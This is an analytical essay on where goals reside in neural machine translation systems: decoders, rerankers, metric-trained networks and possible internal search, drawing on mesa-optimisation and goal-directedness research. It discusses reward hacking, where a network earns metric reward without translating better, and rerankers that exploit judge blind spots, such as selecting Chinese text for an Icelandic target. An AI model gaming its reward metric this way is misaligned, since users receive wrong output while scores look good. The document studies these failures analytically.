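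TranslateGemma's Japanese–English output got worse because of mistranslated names, although other kinds of error became less common. The reward used in training may explain this. Amrhein and Sennrich had found that COMET was insensitive to names, and a reward with the same weakness would do little to prevent such mistakes. The Google team doesn't report testing this explanation, and MetricX may not share COMET's weakness.

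None of these studies measures a known bias both before and after training. One could do so by selecting from the same samples with COMET and with chrF, training one copy of a network on each set of selections, and counting the wrong numbers and names in each copy's greedy output. If the copy trained on COMET's selections made more of these mistakes, the bias would have carried over into its weights. *Mending the Holes* (2026) concerns ways to reduce the broader problem in multilingual translation, which is known as reward hacking when a network learns to earn reward without doing the task better.

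### Replacing the metric

You can distinguish explicit search from its amortised form without looking inside the network by replacing the metric and translating the same sentence again. For example, a team might find that its metric ignores wrong dates and switch to one that penalises them. A reranker will use the new metric immediately, so it can select a translation with the right date if the pool contains one. A network trained on the old metric's selections will keep translating as before until someone retrains it.

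Chen and colleagues list this flexibility among the advantages of reranking, and their results illustrate it. With the same Hy-MT2 weights and sampling method, the selected translations averaged 49.86 ChrF++ when the decoder used MBR with COMET-22, and 47.67 when it reranked with CometKiwi-22.

When Tencent adopted a new judge, the ranking of its Hy-MT2 model changed but the model's translations did not. *Hy-MT3* compares models on a set of difficult Chinese–English texts using both GEMBA and the new judge, TransRubric. GEMBA ranked the largest Hy-MT2 model, at 88.8, ahead of two Gemma 4 models, Qwen3.6-35B and Tower-Plus-72B, which scored between 87.2 and 88.6. TransRubric ranked it behind all four, at 81.4 against 82.1 to 84.7. Improving the translations required training a new model, Hy-MT3. On a separate set of real-world texts, TransRubric found mistranslations in 56.0% of Hy-MT2's outputs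 and 31.8% of Hy-MT3's.

Many current systems would adapt only partly to a new metric. A reranker can use the new metric at once, but if the network was trained with reinforcement learning on the old metric, its candidates will still reflect the old one. A language model may also respond immediately when a user asks for a more formal translation, because it learned in training to take that part of the criterion from the prompt. A quick response to new instructions therefore doesn't prove that the system compares candidates.

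The test also can't rule out a search inside the network. If a network compared possible continuations by some internal standard while computing its next-token probabilities, replacing an external metric would change neither that standard nor the output.

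## Whether a translation network searches internally

The account so far assumes that the network runs no search of its own while it computes next-token probabilities. If it did run one, and picked continuations by some internal standard, it would be a mesa-optimiser, and the decoder would be searching through the results of another search.

Researchers who look for internal search often report that a network "plans", which can mean that it represents a word before writing it, compares several ways the text could continue, or chooses among those continuations by an objective. Only the last makes the network an optimiser under the definition from Hubinger and colleagues, and it is much easier to demonstrate only that a network represents a word in advance.

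### The case against an inner search

Next-token training does little to make a network search for the best translation. Suppose human translators begin with "a" 60% of the time and "an" 40% of the time, but the most common complete translation is "an autogyro", as in the earlier helicopter example. A network that outputs the 60–40 split has an average penalty of 0.67 at that position. A network that searched ahead, found "an autogyro" and gave "an" a probability of 0.95 would have an average penalty of 1.82, and training would push it back towards the split.

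This argument is weaker for networks trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards whole translations that score well. Even ordinary training can reward looking ahead when it improves prediction. A person who writes "an" has usually already chosen the noun, so a network that works out the likely nouns can predict the article better.

The amount of computation is another obstacle to internal search. A decoder that builds five complete continuations of 20 tokens calls the network about 100 times. A network that compared the same continuations within one call would have only a fixed number of layers to do it in, so it would need a way of judging them that takes much less computation.

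The 2022 forum post *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* develops this point against an argument in "Risks from Learned Optimization". Hubinger and colleagues had suggested that training favours compact solutions, and that a search procedure with a simple objective can be a very compact way to encode complicated behaviour. The post replies that gradient descent adjusts a computation of fixed size rather than selecting for the shortest program, so any part of that computation used for search is unavailable for a better direct answer. Human programmers like short programs because they save them time, which may lead them to expect search where training would produce a bundle of heuristics.

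The post makes an exception for tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as solving random mazes. Translation has many regularities, so the argument fits it fairly well. In the comments, the alignment researcher John Wentworth objected that search needn't involve listing candidates and scoring each one. He uses the word for any general method that takes an objective and returns a good solution, and he thinks general-purpose shortcuts can make such methods efficient. The two sides therefore disagree partly about what counts as search, and neither had experiments to settle the rest.

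A language model can get around the fixed number of steps by writing drafts or reasoning before its final translation, because each new token takes another call to the network. In *Ladders in Chaos*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) tested UvA-MT's method of having a model repeatedly revise its own translation. Without outside selection, Qwen3-32B's average COMET score over six target languages rose from 81.33 to 82.11 in the second round and 82.13 in the third. After about five rounds, quality levelled off or fell. Part of the gain came from having more context. In two-sentence passages, the first sentence initially scored worse than the second because the model had translated it before writing what followed. The first sentence caught up in the next round. Such gains don't require the model to compare its drafts and find their faults. Writing out a chain of reasoning is less reliable. *Unlocking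 Reasoning Capability on Machine Translation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that extra computation and generic reasoning were not enough to improve translation, but reasoning designed around drafting and revision helped. In both cases, the intermediate text is outside the network, so it isn't evidence of a search within a single call.

A designed search around the network might also make an inner one less useful. In the Go program AlphaGo and its successor AlphaZero, a trained network guides the kind of tree search that Leblond and colleagues later adapted for translation. Programmers wrote this search, so it isn't a mesa-optimiser, but each call to the network could still contain another search. AlphaZero's training could even encourage an inner search, because it rewards the network for predicting which moves the outer search will favour, and looking a few moves ahead would improve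 those predictions. The forum post's author expected that AlphaZero's network doesn't search, but was more confused about this case.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine built on AlphaZero's design, provides a test of whether a network searches internally. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) removed the engine's tree search and studied its network alone. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. Its developers had trained it on the results of tree searches by an earlier version, which makes it a case of amortised search.

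From 900,000 chess puzzles, Jenner and colleagues kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. They then looked for traces of the third move in the winning sequence, which is the player's own next turn after the opponent's reply. The network has a separate set of internal numbers for each square of the board, so they could test individual squares in three ways:

- **Replacing information.** They overwrote the numbers for one square with those from a slightly altered position. In the tenth layer, doing this to the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the other squares, leaving out the first move's destination and the altered square, averaged 0.55.
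- **Cutting a connection.** Attention is the mechanism by which a transformer passes information between positions. In one part of the network, they blocked a single connection from the third move's destination to the first move's. In more than 10% of the puzzles, this lowered the log odds by over 1.5. Blocking the other 4,095 connections in the same part had a much smaller effect.
- **Reading out the move.** They trained a small program to predict the third move's destination from the internal numbers. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of the network.

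The network therefore represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one, at least in difficult puzzles. Training can produce look-ahead even in a network designed to work inside a tree search. The closest parallel in translation is a network trained on the results of MBR or reranking, since an ordinary translation network isn't trained on search results.

Jenner and colleagues followed one line of play and did not test whether the network compares several. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, and gives evidence that it considers alternative sequences of moves. How far it looks ahead depends heavily on the position.

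It is more doubtful that the network uses an objective to choose among those futures. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move that the same network would prefer after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer preferred the winning move but the final output was a different move. The tests from the earlier study still found look-ahead in these puzzles. However, the late layers increasingly favoured safe moves, and 87.3% of the solutions involved a sacrifice. When they altered the network's internal numbers to reduce its preference for limiting the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

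The network also estimates who will win from any position. In 97.0% of the puzzles, this estimate was higher after the winning move than after the move the network preferred, so a program that compared only those two estimates would nearly always have chosen correctly. The tree search that generates the training targets would have put an average of 93.1% of its weight on the winning move, so the training objective was not at fault either. The network may still contain a search whose result other parts sometimes override, but its output doesn't consistently follow its own estimate of which future is best.

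### Preparing for later words

A language model's internal state at one word often contains information about words it hasn't written yet. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two explanations. In "pre-caching", the network computes something because it will help with later tokens, even though it doesn't help with the next one. In "breadcrumbs", whatever helps with the next token happens to help later as well. For example, the information that a subject is plural can help the network choose both the verb it is about to write and a pronoun ten words later.

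Ordinary training can produce pre-caching. Later positions use the results of earlier ones through attention, so gradient descent adjusts the computation at each word partly to reduce the penalties on later words. Wu, Morris and Levine blocked this part of the training signal in what they called myopic training, so that each position learned only to predict its own next token.

The 124-million-parameter GPT-2 design had an average penalty per token of 3.28 with ordinary training, 3.40 with myopic training, and 5.33 when it could not use earlier positions at all. The myopic network therefore kept about 94% of the benefit of context without being trained to prepare for later words, which favours the breadcrumbs explanation.

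Pre-caching did appear when the task required it. In an artificial problem, the network sometimes had to add up a function of the previous ten inputs, which was too much to compute at once. In one version, ordinary training reduced the error to 0.003, while myopic training left it at 1.03, not far below the 1.26 for always answering zero. The ordinarily trained network had learned to compute each input's value in advance and store it, which prepares for later outputs but doesn't involve comparing alternatives.

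The benefit of pre-caching on ordinary text grew with size in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, so the GPT-2 result may not describe today's much larger models. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) nevertheless found more support for breadcrumbs in Google's Gemma 2. Pre-cached features contributed less than features with a direct use to predicting tokens up to five places further ahead.

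### Rhyme words before the line

Rhyming verse gives clearer evidence that a model can choose a word in advance and write towards it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a more readable substitute for parts of the network, made up of "features" that tend to respond to recognisable concepts. They used the substitute to form hypotheses about which features influenced others, then tested these by altering features in the original model.

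In one couplet, the first line ended in "grab it" and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Changing these features at the line break changed the final word, but changing them at other tokens had no effect. The "rabbit" features also made the model more likely to write "like", which sets up the comparison. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model switched to wording that led to "habit".

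Lindsey and colleagues then inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 randomly chosen poems. The model ended the line with the inserted word 70% of the time, often restructuring the whole line to reach it. But they found planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated, either because their tools missed some or because the model doesn't always plan. They also describe their published examples as success cases.

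The "rabbit" and "habit" features were active together, but the experiments don't show that the model worked out a line for each word and judged which was better. Both features may have become active simply because the words rhyme, and the stronger one may then have shaped the line. A network's last layer similarly scores every token in the vocabulary without working out what would follow any of them.

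*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* sets a stricter standard for planning, under which an internal representation must help cause both the later word and the earlier text that prepares for it. Some models met this standard in simple cases, where features for "accountant" caused them to write "an" instead of "a", and removing those features changed the output. In rhyming couplets, models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even large ones seldom planned far ahead. *What's the Plan?* (2026) used simpler methods on many models and found that altering a model's internal state before it wrote the word could also change a rhyme or the answer to a question.

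How far ahead a network prepares also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much information a network's internal state contains about the tokens it will write. In an artificial language where grammar largely determined each token, the state contained information mainly about the next few tokens. When the network had to find a path through a graph, the state also contained information about tokens much further ahead.

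### From language models to translators

Finding a representation of a future word would be weaker evidence of planning in a translation network than in a model writing a rhyming poem. The source sentence determines most of the translation's content, so a network that has processed "pleut" would probably represent rain from the start, even without planning where the word will go. Evidence of planning would have to concern something the source leaves open, such as a choice between two good wordings.

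Lindsey and colleagues' multilingual experiments suggest how a network could carry meaning between languages without searching. They asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features they classed as multilingual, 20 were active for all three prompts, while other features tracked the language. By swapping groups of features, they could change the request from an opposite to a synonym, the word from "small" to "hot", or the language of the answer, without changing the rest of the task. A translation network might likewise turn source words into features shared between languages, then use language features to determine the output words.

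But the model gave single-word answers and wasn't translating, so the experiments can't show how a network orders the words in a sentence or chooses between paraphrases. If dedicated translation models also represent content and language separately, that could help explain why reranking sometimes selected an accurate translation in the wrong language.

None of these experiments on planning and look-ahead examined a network built only for translation. Researchers have looked inside such networks for other purposes, as in a 2016 study by Shi, Padhi and Knight, cited by Wu, Morris and Levine, on whether translation networks learn the syntax of the source language. But a network can learn syntax without comparing possible translations.

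The decoding experiments provide some evidence from outside the network. If a network searched effectively for its most probable translation and favoured the tokens leading to it, greedy decoding would find that translation. In Stahlberg and Byrne's tests, even not counting cases where the most probable translation was empty, greedy decoding missed it for about 22% of the sentences. That counts against an effective internal search for the most probable translation in that network, but not against a weaker search or one with a different objective.

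Success at greedy decoding doesn't prove that a network searches internally. Kim and Rush's student network did almost as well with greedy decoding as with beam search, but this could be because its probabilities were more concentrated. To distinguish this explanation from internal search, researchers would have to show that the network represents competing translations and that changing its internal assessment of one changes which it favours.

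## Whether the goal belongs to the network, the decoder or the whole system

No experiment has yet shown a translation network running a search of its own. The searches that anyone can verify are in the decoders, and each decoder divides the work with the network differently:

| Method | What proposes | What scores | What selects | Where the objective comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single random sample | Network | Network | Random number generator | No objective at run time |
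| Beam search | Network | Network | Decoder | Human translations, through training |
| Beam search with a length reward | Network | Network plus a length term | Decoder | Training data and the developers' correction |
| MBR | Network | Metric, against the network's samples | Decoder | The metric and the network's distribution |
| QE reranking | Network | QE metric | Decoder | Human ratings, through the metric's training |
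| UvA-MT | Two language models | One of the same models | Vote count | An instruction in English |
| Genetic algorithm | Random edits to the network's candidates | One or more metrics | Decoder | The metrics |
| Network trained on a metric, greedy decoding | Vocabulary | Network | Decoder, one token at a time | The metric, through training |

Beam search, MBR and QE reranking all look for the candidate with the highest score S, but the network's probabilities enter S differently:

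$$S_{\text{beam}}(y) = \log p(y \mid x)$$

$$S_{\text{MBR}}(y) = \sum_{y'} p(y' \mid x)\, u(y, y')$$

$$S_{\text{QE}}(y) = r(y; x)$$

Beam search scores candidates by the network's probability, p. In MBR, p measures how likely each translation is to be right, and an outside metric u determines how much credit a candidate gets for resembling that translation. QE reranking leaves p out of the score, so the network affects the result only through the candidates it generates. Jon and Bojar's genetic algorithm weakened that influence further by creating candidates of its own. When the network is instead trained on a metric, the score is log p again, but the metric has helped to shape p.

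### The case for the decoder

The most direct answer is that any goal belongs to the decoder. The argument has three premises:

1. A translation system shows goal-like behaviour when it selects outputs because they score highly on some standard.
2. The decoder does the selecting.
3. Replacing the decoder changes that standard, even if the network's weights stay the same.

There is good evidence that changing the decoder affects which translation the system chooses. Given the same samples, MBR chose translations with more wrong numbers when Amrhein and Sennrich replaced BLEU with COMET as the utility. But changing the network matters just as much. Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar ran beam search on a translation network and on a grammar correction network, and the system translated with the first and corrected grammar with the second. Code that returns the highest-scoring text has no standard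 for choosing a text until something supplies the scores, and in beam search the network supplies them.

One could count whatever computes the score as part of the decoder. This is natural for quality estimation (QE) reranking, where a model separate from the translation model scores the candidate translations. For beam search, it would make the network part of the decoder, so saying that the goal belongs to the decoder would no longer distinguish the decoder from the network.

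The claim that the decoder does the selecting is literally true of most rows in the table, but less clear for UvA-MT. There, Gemini 3.5 Flash compared the translations two at a time, and the program around it only added up the results. The boundary between network and program is also partly a matter of packaging. The forum post *Inner Optimization Mechanisms in Neural Nets* points out that a small piece of a network can pick the larger of two numbers. One way to do this is

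$$\max(a, b) = b + \text{ReLU}(a - b)$$

where ReLU, a standard component of neural networks, turns negative numbers into zero. A knockout tournament of such comparisons finds the highest of 64 scores in six rounds. Engineers could therefore build the last step of a reranker into a network without changing a single translation. It would be odd if this moved the system's goal from one place to another.

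The remaining premise, that goal-like behaviour is selection for a score, excludes networks trained on the results of search. Kim and Rush trained a student network on its teacher's beam search output. With greedy decoding, the student did almost as well as the teacher did with beam search. An observer would struggle to tell from the output alone which system had compared longer stretches of text. A defender of the argument can reply that the student only reproduces the results of an earlier selection. That is consistent, but it makes "goal-like behaviour" a claim about how the output was produced rather than about the behaviour itself.

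The argument is therefore most convincing for QE reranking with a separate judge, and least convincing for beam search on raw probabilities.

### How much of the narrowing the network does

Someone who attributes the goal to the network can object that the decoder narrows the choice of translation very little. A 20-token translation is one of about 2²⁹⁹ possible strings. If the network's uncertainty is 2 bits per token, equivalent to choosing among four equally likely tokens, then 40 bits remain over 20 tokens, or about a trillion plausible strings. The network has therefore removed 259 bits. Picking the best of 64 candidates removes at most 6 more.

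A real network's predictions may be less certain, but this barely changes the comparison. Kim and Rush's student model trained on human translations had a perplexity of 8.2 on such translations, or about 3 bits per token. At that rate, 61 bits would be left and 238 would still come from the network.

However, a bit count measures how far something narrows the options, not whether it narrows them towards any standard. Picking one of a trillion plausible strings at random narrows the options by about 40 bits without comparing any of them. Many of the network's 259 bits come only from ruling out strings that aren't sentences in the target language, which a network could do without seeing the source text.

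The network's narrowing also comes from selection during training, and researchers have not found the network comparing options at run time. A phrase book narrows a traveller's options too, from every possible string of words to a few hundred sentences, but we wouldn't normally say that it chooses them.

Selection can easily move from run time into the weights when a model is trained on search results. Going by the average probability of the greedy output, singling out that output takes another 6.8 bits for the student trained on human translations but only 2.6 for the one trained on beam search output, a difference of about 4 bits. The count therefore depends on how selection is divided between training and run time, and it doesn't settle which part of the system has the goal.

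### Structure or behaviour

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish a system's goal, which is what it optimises for, from its purpose, which is what something else optimised it to do. In their example, most plants carry out heuristics that evolution selected, while humans also run goal-directed searches in their brains. On present evidence, a translation network is more like a plant. Its purpose is to predict what a human translator would write next, and it may have no goal.

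Under this definition, an optimiser must carry out a search and contain the explicit objective that guides it. A beam search program without a network meets only the first requirement, because it has no scores. The program and the network together meet both. In quality estimation (QE) reranking, the program and the QE model meet both without the translation model, which supplies the candidate translations.

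None of these is a mesa-optimiser, because programmers wrote the search. A similar case is TreeQN, a reinforcement-learning agent with a tree search built into its network, which Hubinger and colleagues describe as an optimiser by design. "Inner Optimization Mechanisms in Neural Nets" uses the word more loosely and includes language models that write out several plans and then compare them.

The distinction matters because anyone can read a designed decoder's objective in its code, which isn't possible for a mesa-optimiser. The coded score can still differ from what people want. For example, CometKiwi gave a high score to Chinese text when the translation should have been in Icelandic.

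Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, treats the engine of optimisation and the thing it works on as a single system. He calls the whole an optimising system if it tends towards a small set of target states from a wide range of starting points, even when it is disturbed on the way. One of his examples is a program that repeatedly improves an estimate of the square root of two. If someone overwrites the estimate halfway through, the program still arrives at the right answer.

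We can apply the same test to decoders by imagining that someone corrupts the text during decoding. Greedy decoding never revises an earlier token, so a wrong fifth word stays wrong. With a beam of 5, corrupting one partial translation leaves four others, and the damaged one will probably drop out. In MBR with 64 pseudo-references and utilities between 0 and 1, corrupting one pseudo-reference shifts a candidate's average utility by at most 1/64. The genetic algorithm continually corrupts its own texts as it searches and discards the versions that score badly.

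By this standard, the genetic algorithm is the most robust optimising system in the table, though its translations were terrible when it evolved them for QE alone. The states it moved towards were texts with high QE scores.

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (*Discovering Agents*, 2022) object that Flint's definition leaves open which part of an optimising system is the agent. Flint suggests looking for a part that can be redirected towards a different target, but they point out that intervening on almost any part of a system changes its outcomes. The argument that the goal belongs to the decoder has the same weakness, because replacing either the decoder or the network can redirect the system.

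### Whichever description predicts best

The philosopher Daniel Dennett judges systems by how well people can predict them. His *Intentional Systems* (1971) describes three ways for an opponent to predict a chess computer's next move. From the physical stance, the opponent works out what the circuits will do. From the design stance, the opponent follows the program's instructions. From the intentional stance, the opponent assumes the computer has certain goals and information and will make the most rational move.

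Dennett's *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) defines an intentional system as any system that the intentional stance predicts well, "whatever its innards". This contradicts the idea that optimisation depends on internal structure. This standard is also easy to meet. The examples in *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) include thermostats and even lightning, which an electrician described as wanting to find the best way to the ground.

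Which goal best predicts a translation system's output depends on how hard the decoder searches. If we assume that Stahlberg and Byrne's Transformer, with a beam of 10, aims for the most probable output, we predict the right text for only 42.3% of sentences. For more than half of them, we predict an empty translation, which the system never returned. If we assume instead that it aims for a reasonable translation, we can't predict the exact wording, but we correctly predict that the output will be a reasonable translation. The second assumption therefore describes the whole system better, even though that goal appears nowhere in its code.

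With 1,024 candidates, we may predict the system's output better by assuming that it aims for a high score from its judge than by assuming that it aims for a good translation. The English–Icelandic reranker selected Chinese text, which would be unexpected if its goal were good Icelandic.

Dennett wrote that the best chess computers of 1971 had become too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance. Today's translation networks are similarly hard to predict this way, but their decoders usually aren't. An engineer can follow a reranker's loop line by line while treating the network as a source of plausible translations. Dennett allows people to switch stances freely, so on his account one can attribute a goal to the whole system while describing the decoder as a mechanism.

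In "True Believers", Daniel Dennett argues that belief is an objective phenomenon, although people can detect it only by adopting the intentional stance and checking whether its predictions succeed. The same reasoning would make it a matter of fact whether describing a system as aiming for a high COMET score predicts its behaviour well, but it would not make it a matter of fact which component has that aim.

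### What would adapt

Kenton and colleagues propose a causal test, under which a system is an agent if it would change its policy on learning that its actions affected the world differently. If someone rebuilt a heater so that it cooled the room, an existing thermostat would behave as before, so it isn't an agent by itself. Its designers would have built a different thermostat had they known, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Similarly, a policy trained by reinforcement learning stays fixed until someone retrains it, so it is an agent only when considered together with its training process.

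A translation network trained on a metric and decoded greedily closely resembles a fixed policy. Replacing the metric does not change its translations until developers retrain the network, so the agent, if there is one, includes the training process.

A reranker is harder to classify. It responds at once to a new judge that penalises wrong dates. But if the new judge is MetricX, which gives lower scores to better translations, code that picks the highest score will return the worst candidate, just as the thermostat would keep cooling a cold room. So whether the reranker adapts depends on whether one treats the scores as part of the world or as information the decoder reads. Kenton and colleagues accept that such results depend on which variables a model includes.

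Another of their examples closely matches QE reranking. In actor-critic reinforcement learning, a critic predicts the reward of each possible action, and an actor takes the action with the highest prediction. If R is the actual reward and Y the critic's prediction for the chosen action, the critic maximises

$$W = -(R - Y)^2$$

while the actor maximises Y. A detailed model of this system contains two agents, one that aims for accurate predictions and one that follows them. Neither has the reward itself as its objective, yet together they steer towards it. A coarser model that leaves out the critic contains one agent that pursues the reward. Kenton and colleagues consider both models accurate.

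A QE metric learns to predict human ratings, like the critic, and the decoder follows its predictions, like the actor. If readers' preferences changed, the decoder's choices would change only after someone retrained the metric on new ratings. On this account, the system is steering towards translation quality even though no component in the detailed model maximises it. The analogy is weaker once the metric's training ends, because the metric no longer adapts.

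### Can goal-directedness be measured?

A number might seem to offer a way round these disputes. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into one by calculating how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it optimises a utility function U than by guessing at random. For one choice among n options with known utilities, the measure is

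$$\text{MEG}_U = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{e^{\beta U(d)}}{\sum_{d'} e^{\beta U(d')}} - \log \frac{1}{n}\right]$$

Here d is the option the system chooses, and the average runs over its actual choices. The parameter β sets how competent the predicted optimiser is, so imperfect optimisers can also count as having goals under this measure.

A decoder that picks the higher-scoring of two candidates 80% of the time has a goal-directedness of 0.19 nats. If it always picks the higher-scoring one, this rises to 0.69 nats. QE reranking with 64 candidates always picks the highest-scoring one, so its goal-directedness is ln 64, or 4.16 nats (6 bits), the maximum for a choice among 64. With a single candidate, goal-directedness is zero because the decoder has no choice to make.

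All these figures are calculated for a fixed set of candidates. One could credit the whole system with only what reranking adds by using the network's own distribution as the baseline instead of random guessing, and allowing any utility function of the judge's score. The measure is then the KL divergence between the reranker's output and a single sample from the network, which is at most 3.17 nats for 64 candidates.

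A system's goal-directedness score depends heavily on what it is measured against. Any program that always gives the same output is maximally goal-directed towards that output if the utility function rewards exactly that output. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that measuring a language model against its own text would not be very insightful. They also prove that when a system affects a result only through an intermediate variable, it scores at least as high for that variable as for the result. A translation system affects readers only through its text, so its score for text is always at least as high as its score for readers' satisfaction.

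A high success rate is weak evidence of goal-directedness when success is easy. In one set of gridworld experiments, optimal policies scored lower on goal-directedness towards the specified reward when the target area was larger. Similarly, a good translation is little evidence that the decoder was optimising for quality if nearly every candidate was good.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that no objective measure of goal-directedness is possible. In one of their examples, every route through a maze leads into a black hole, so a mouse that wants to reach the hole behaves like one that wanders at random. Similarly, if all 64 translations in a pool are identical, a reranker gives the same result as choosing at random.

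They also raise the problem of how specifically to describe a goal. A mouse that goes for cheese might want that particular piece, any cheese, or to stop being hungry. A reranker's goal could be a good translation, a high CometKiwi score, or a high CometKiwi score among texts of ordinary length. The Icelandic example distinguishes the first two descriptions, but other descriptions will fit equally well until someone finds a case that distinguishes them too.

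Everitt and colleagues offer an alternative, which is to estimate what a system is capable of and then compare its behaviour with the best it could have done. The earlier comparison of Soetedjo and colleagues' MBR results with the best scores available from their pool uses the same method. By that standard, the decoder clearly pursued COMET, its utility metric, and did not pursue BLEU.

Rajcic and Søgaard's objections seem stronger for networks than for decoders, because researchers have to infer any goal inside a network but can read from a reranker's scoring rule which number the program maximises. The rule may still leave more than one way to describe the system's goal.

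### Perhaps no part has a goal

A sceptic can accept all of this and still deny that translation systems have goals in any interesting sense. A standard decoder keeps nothing from one sentence to the next. It has no model of how a translation will affect its reader, and it can only return text. It never picks a slightly worse translation now to get better ones later.

Kenton and colleagues mention stricter criteria that would support this view. Ngo (2020) requires self-awareness, planning, consequentialism, scale, coherence and flexibility. Beam search looks a few tokens ahead, which is a little like planning, and a reranker applies the same standard to every sentence, which is a form of coherence. But neither evaluates the consequences of its output beyond the score, and both usually operate at the scale of a single sentence or document. Neither seems to have anything that corresponds to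 self-awareness.

The sceptic's weakest argument seems to be that the system keeps no memory between sentences, since a chess program that keeps no memory of past games can still try to win the current one. The system's lack of a model of its readers is a stronger objection, because goals in the ordinary sense concern outcomes in the world, and a decoder's score concerns only text.

Developers could weaken that objection without adding a model of readers to the decoder. Kenton and colleagues discuss a recommender system that maximises the clicks predicted by a model of its user. If developers build that model from data on past users, a change in how content influences people will change the predictions and then the recommendations. Kenton and colleagues argue that one can then describe the system as influencing users in a goal-directed way. A translation company that kept retraining its metric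 on readers' ratings of its own output would create a similar loop, and the process that responded to readers would then include the company.

The sceptic's description also fits systems built from general-purpose language models less well. UvA-MT's models revised their drafts, and the same networks can do much more than translate. Showing that they have goals in other settings would require separate evidence.

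### Replacing one part at a time

Swapping parts can test these answers against each other. If the goal belongs to the decoder, replacing the network should change how well the system meets its standard but not the standard itself. If the goal belongs to the network, it should survive a change of decoder. If it belongs to the whole, replacing either part can change the standard, and the effect of one part may depend on the other. The expected effects differ between methods:

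| Change | Beam search | MBR | QE reranking | Network trained on a metric, greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the network | New objective | New beliefs, same utility | Same objective, new candidates | The metric's influence disappears |
| Swap the metric | No metric to swap | New utility | New objective | No effect until retraining |
| Remove the search | Output is less probable | Agreement no longer counts | The judge no longer counts | Much of the metric's influence remains |

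When Freitag and colleagues replaced beam search with MBR decoding using BLEURT, the system's translations became far less probable under the same network, so the system no longer favoured the translations the network ranked highest. Stahlberg and Byrne's switch from beam search to exact search showed that changing the decoder can change the output even when the objective stays the same.

Tan and colleagues used the same judge with five sizes of Qwen2.5, and the larger models gave better results. The objective stayed the same while the quality varied, as the decoder account predicts for QE reranking. When the decoder searches by probability, changing the network also changes the objective. For example, exact search returned an empty answer to most instructions with LLaMA but to few with Guanaco.

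Freitag and colleagues also compared systems in which both the network and the decoder varied. Changing the decoder raised the human rating with the larger network but lowered it with the smaller one, so the decoder doesn't account for a fixed share of the system's success.

The earlier test, in which the metric is replaced, distinguishes a metric that a reranker applies at run time from one that has already shaped a network's weights.

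Switching from beam search to greedy decoding barely reduced the translation quality of Kim and Rush's student network if it had been trained on beam search output, but reduced it much more if it had been trained on human translations. Finkelstein and colleagues trained a network on MBR output, then decoded with beam search instead of MBR. The network kept more of the general improvement than of the bias toward high BLEURT scores.

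The system can still translate without comparing candidates, though less well, as Eikema and Aziz's single samples showed. Removing the network would do far more damage, because best-of-64 would then select from 64 random strings.

A more demanding test would train the network on one metric and rerank its output with a conflicting one. Finkelstein and colleagues came close when they trained a network on translations chosen with BLEURT and then reranked its output with MetricX. But their average scores don't show which metric determined the output where the two disagreed.

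The result would probably depend on how many candidates the decoder examined. Suppose that training on metric A has made translation 1 about 7.4 times as probable as translation 2, that the network produces no others, and that the reranker's metric B prefers translation 2. The reranker returns translation 2 whenever it appears in the pool:

$$P(\text{translation 2}) = 1 - \left(\frac{7.4}{8.4}\right)^{N}$$

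With one candidate, the probability is 12%, so the output usually follows metric A. The probability rises to 64% with 8 candidates and to over 99.9% with 64 candidates, at which point the output nearly always follows metric B. The network and both metrics are the same in all three cases.
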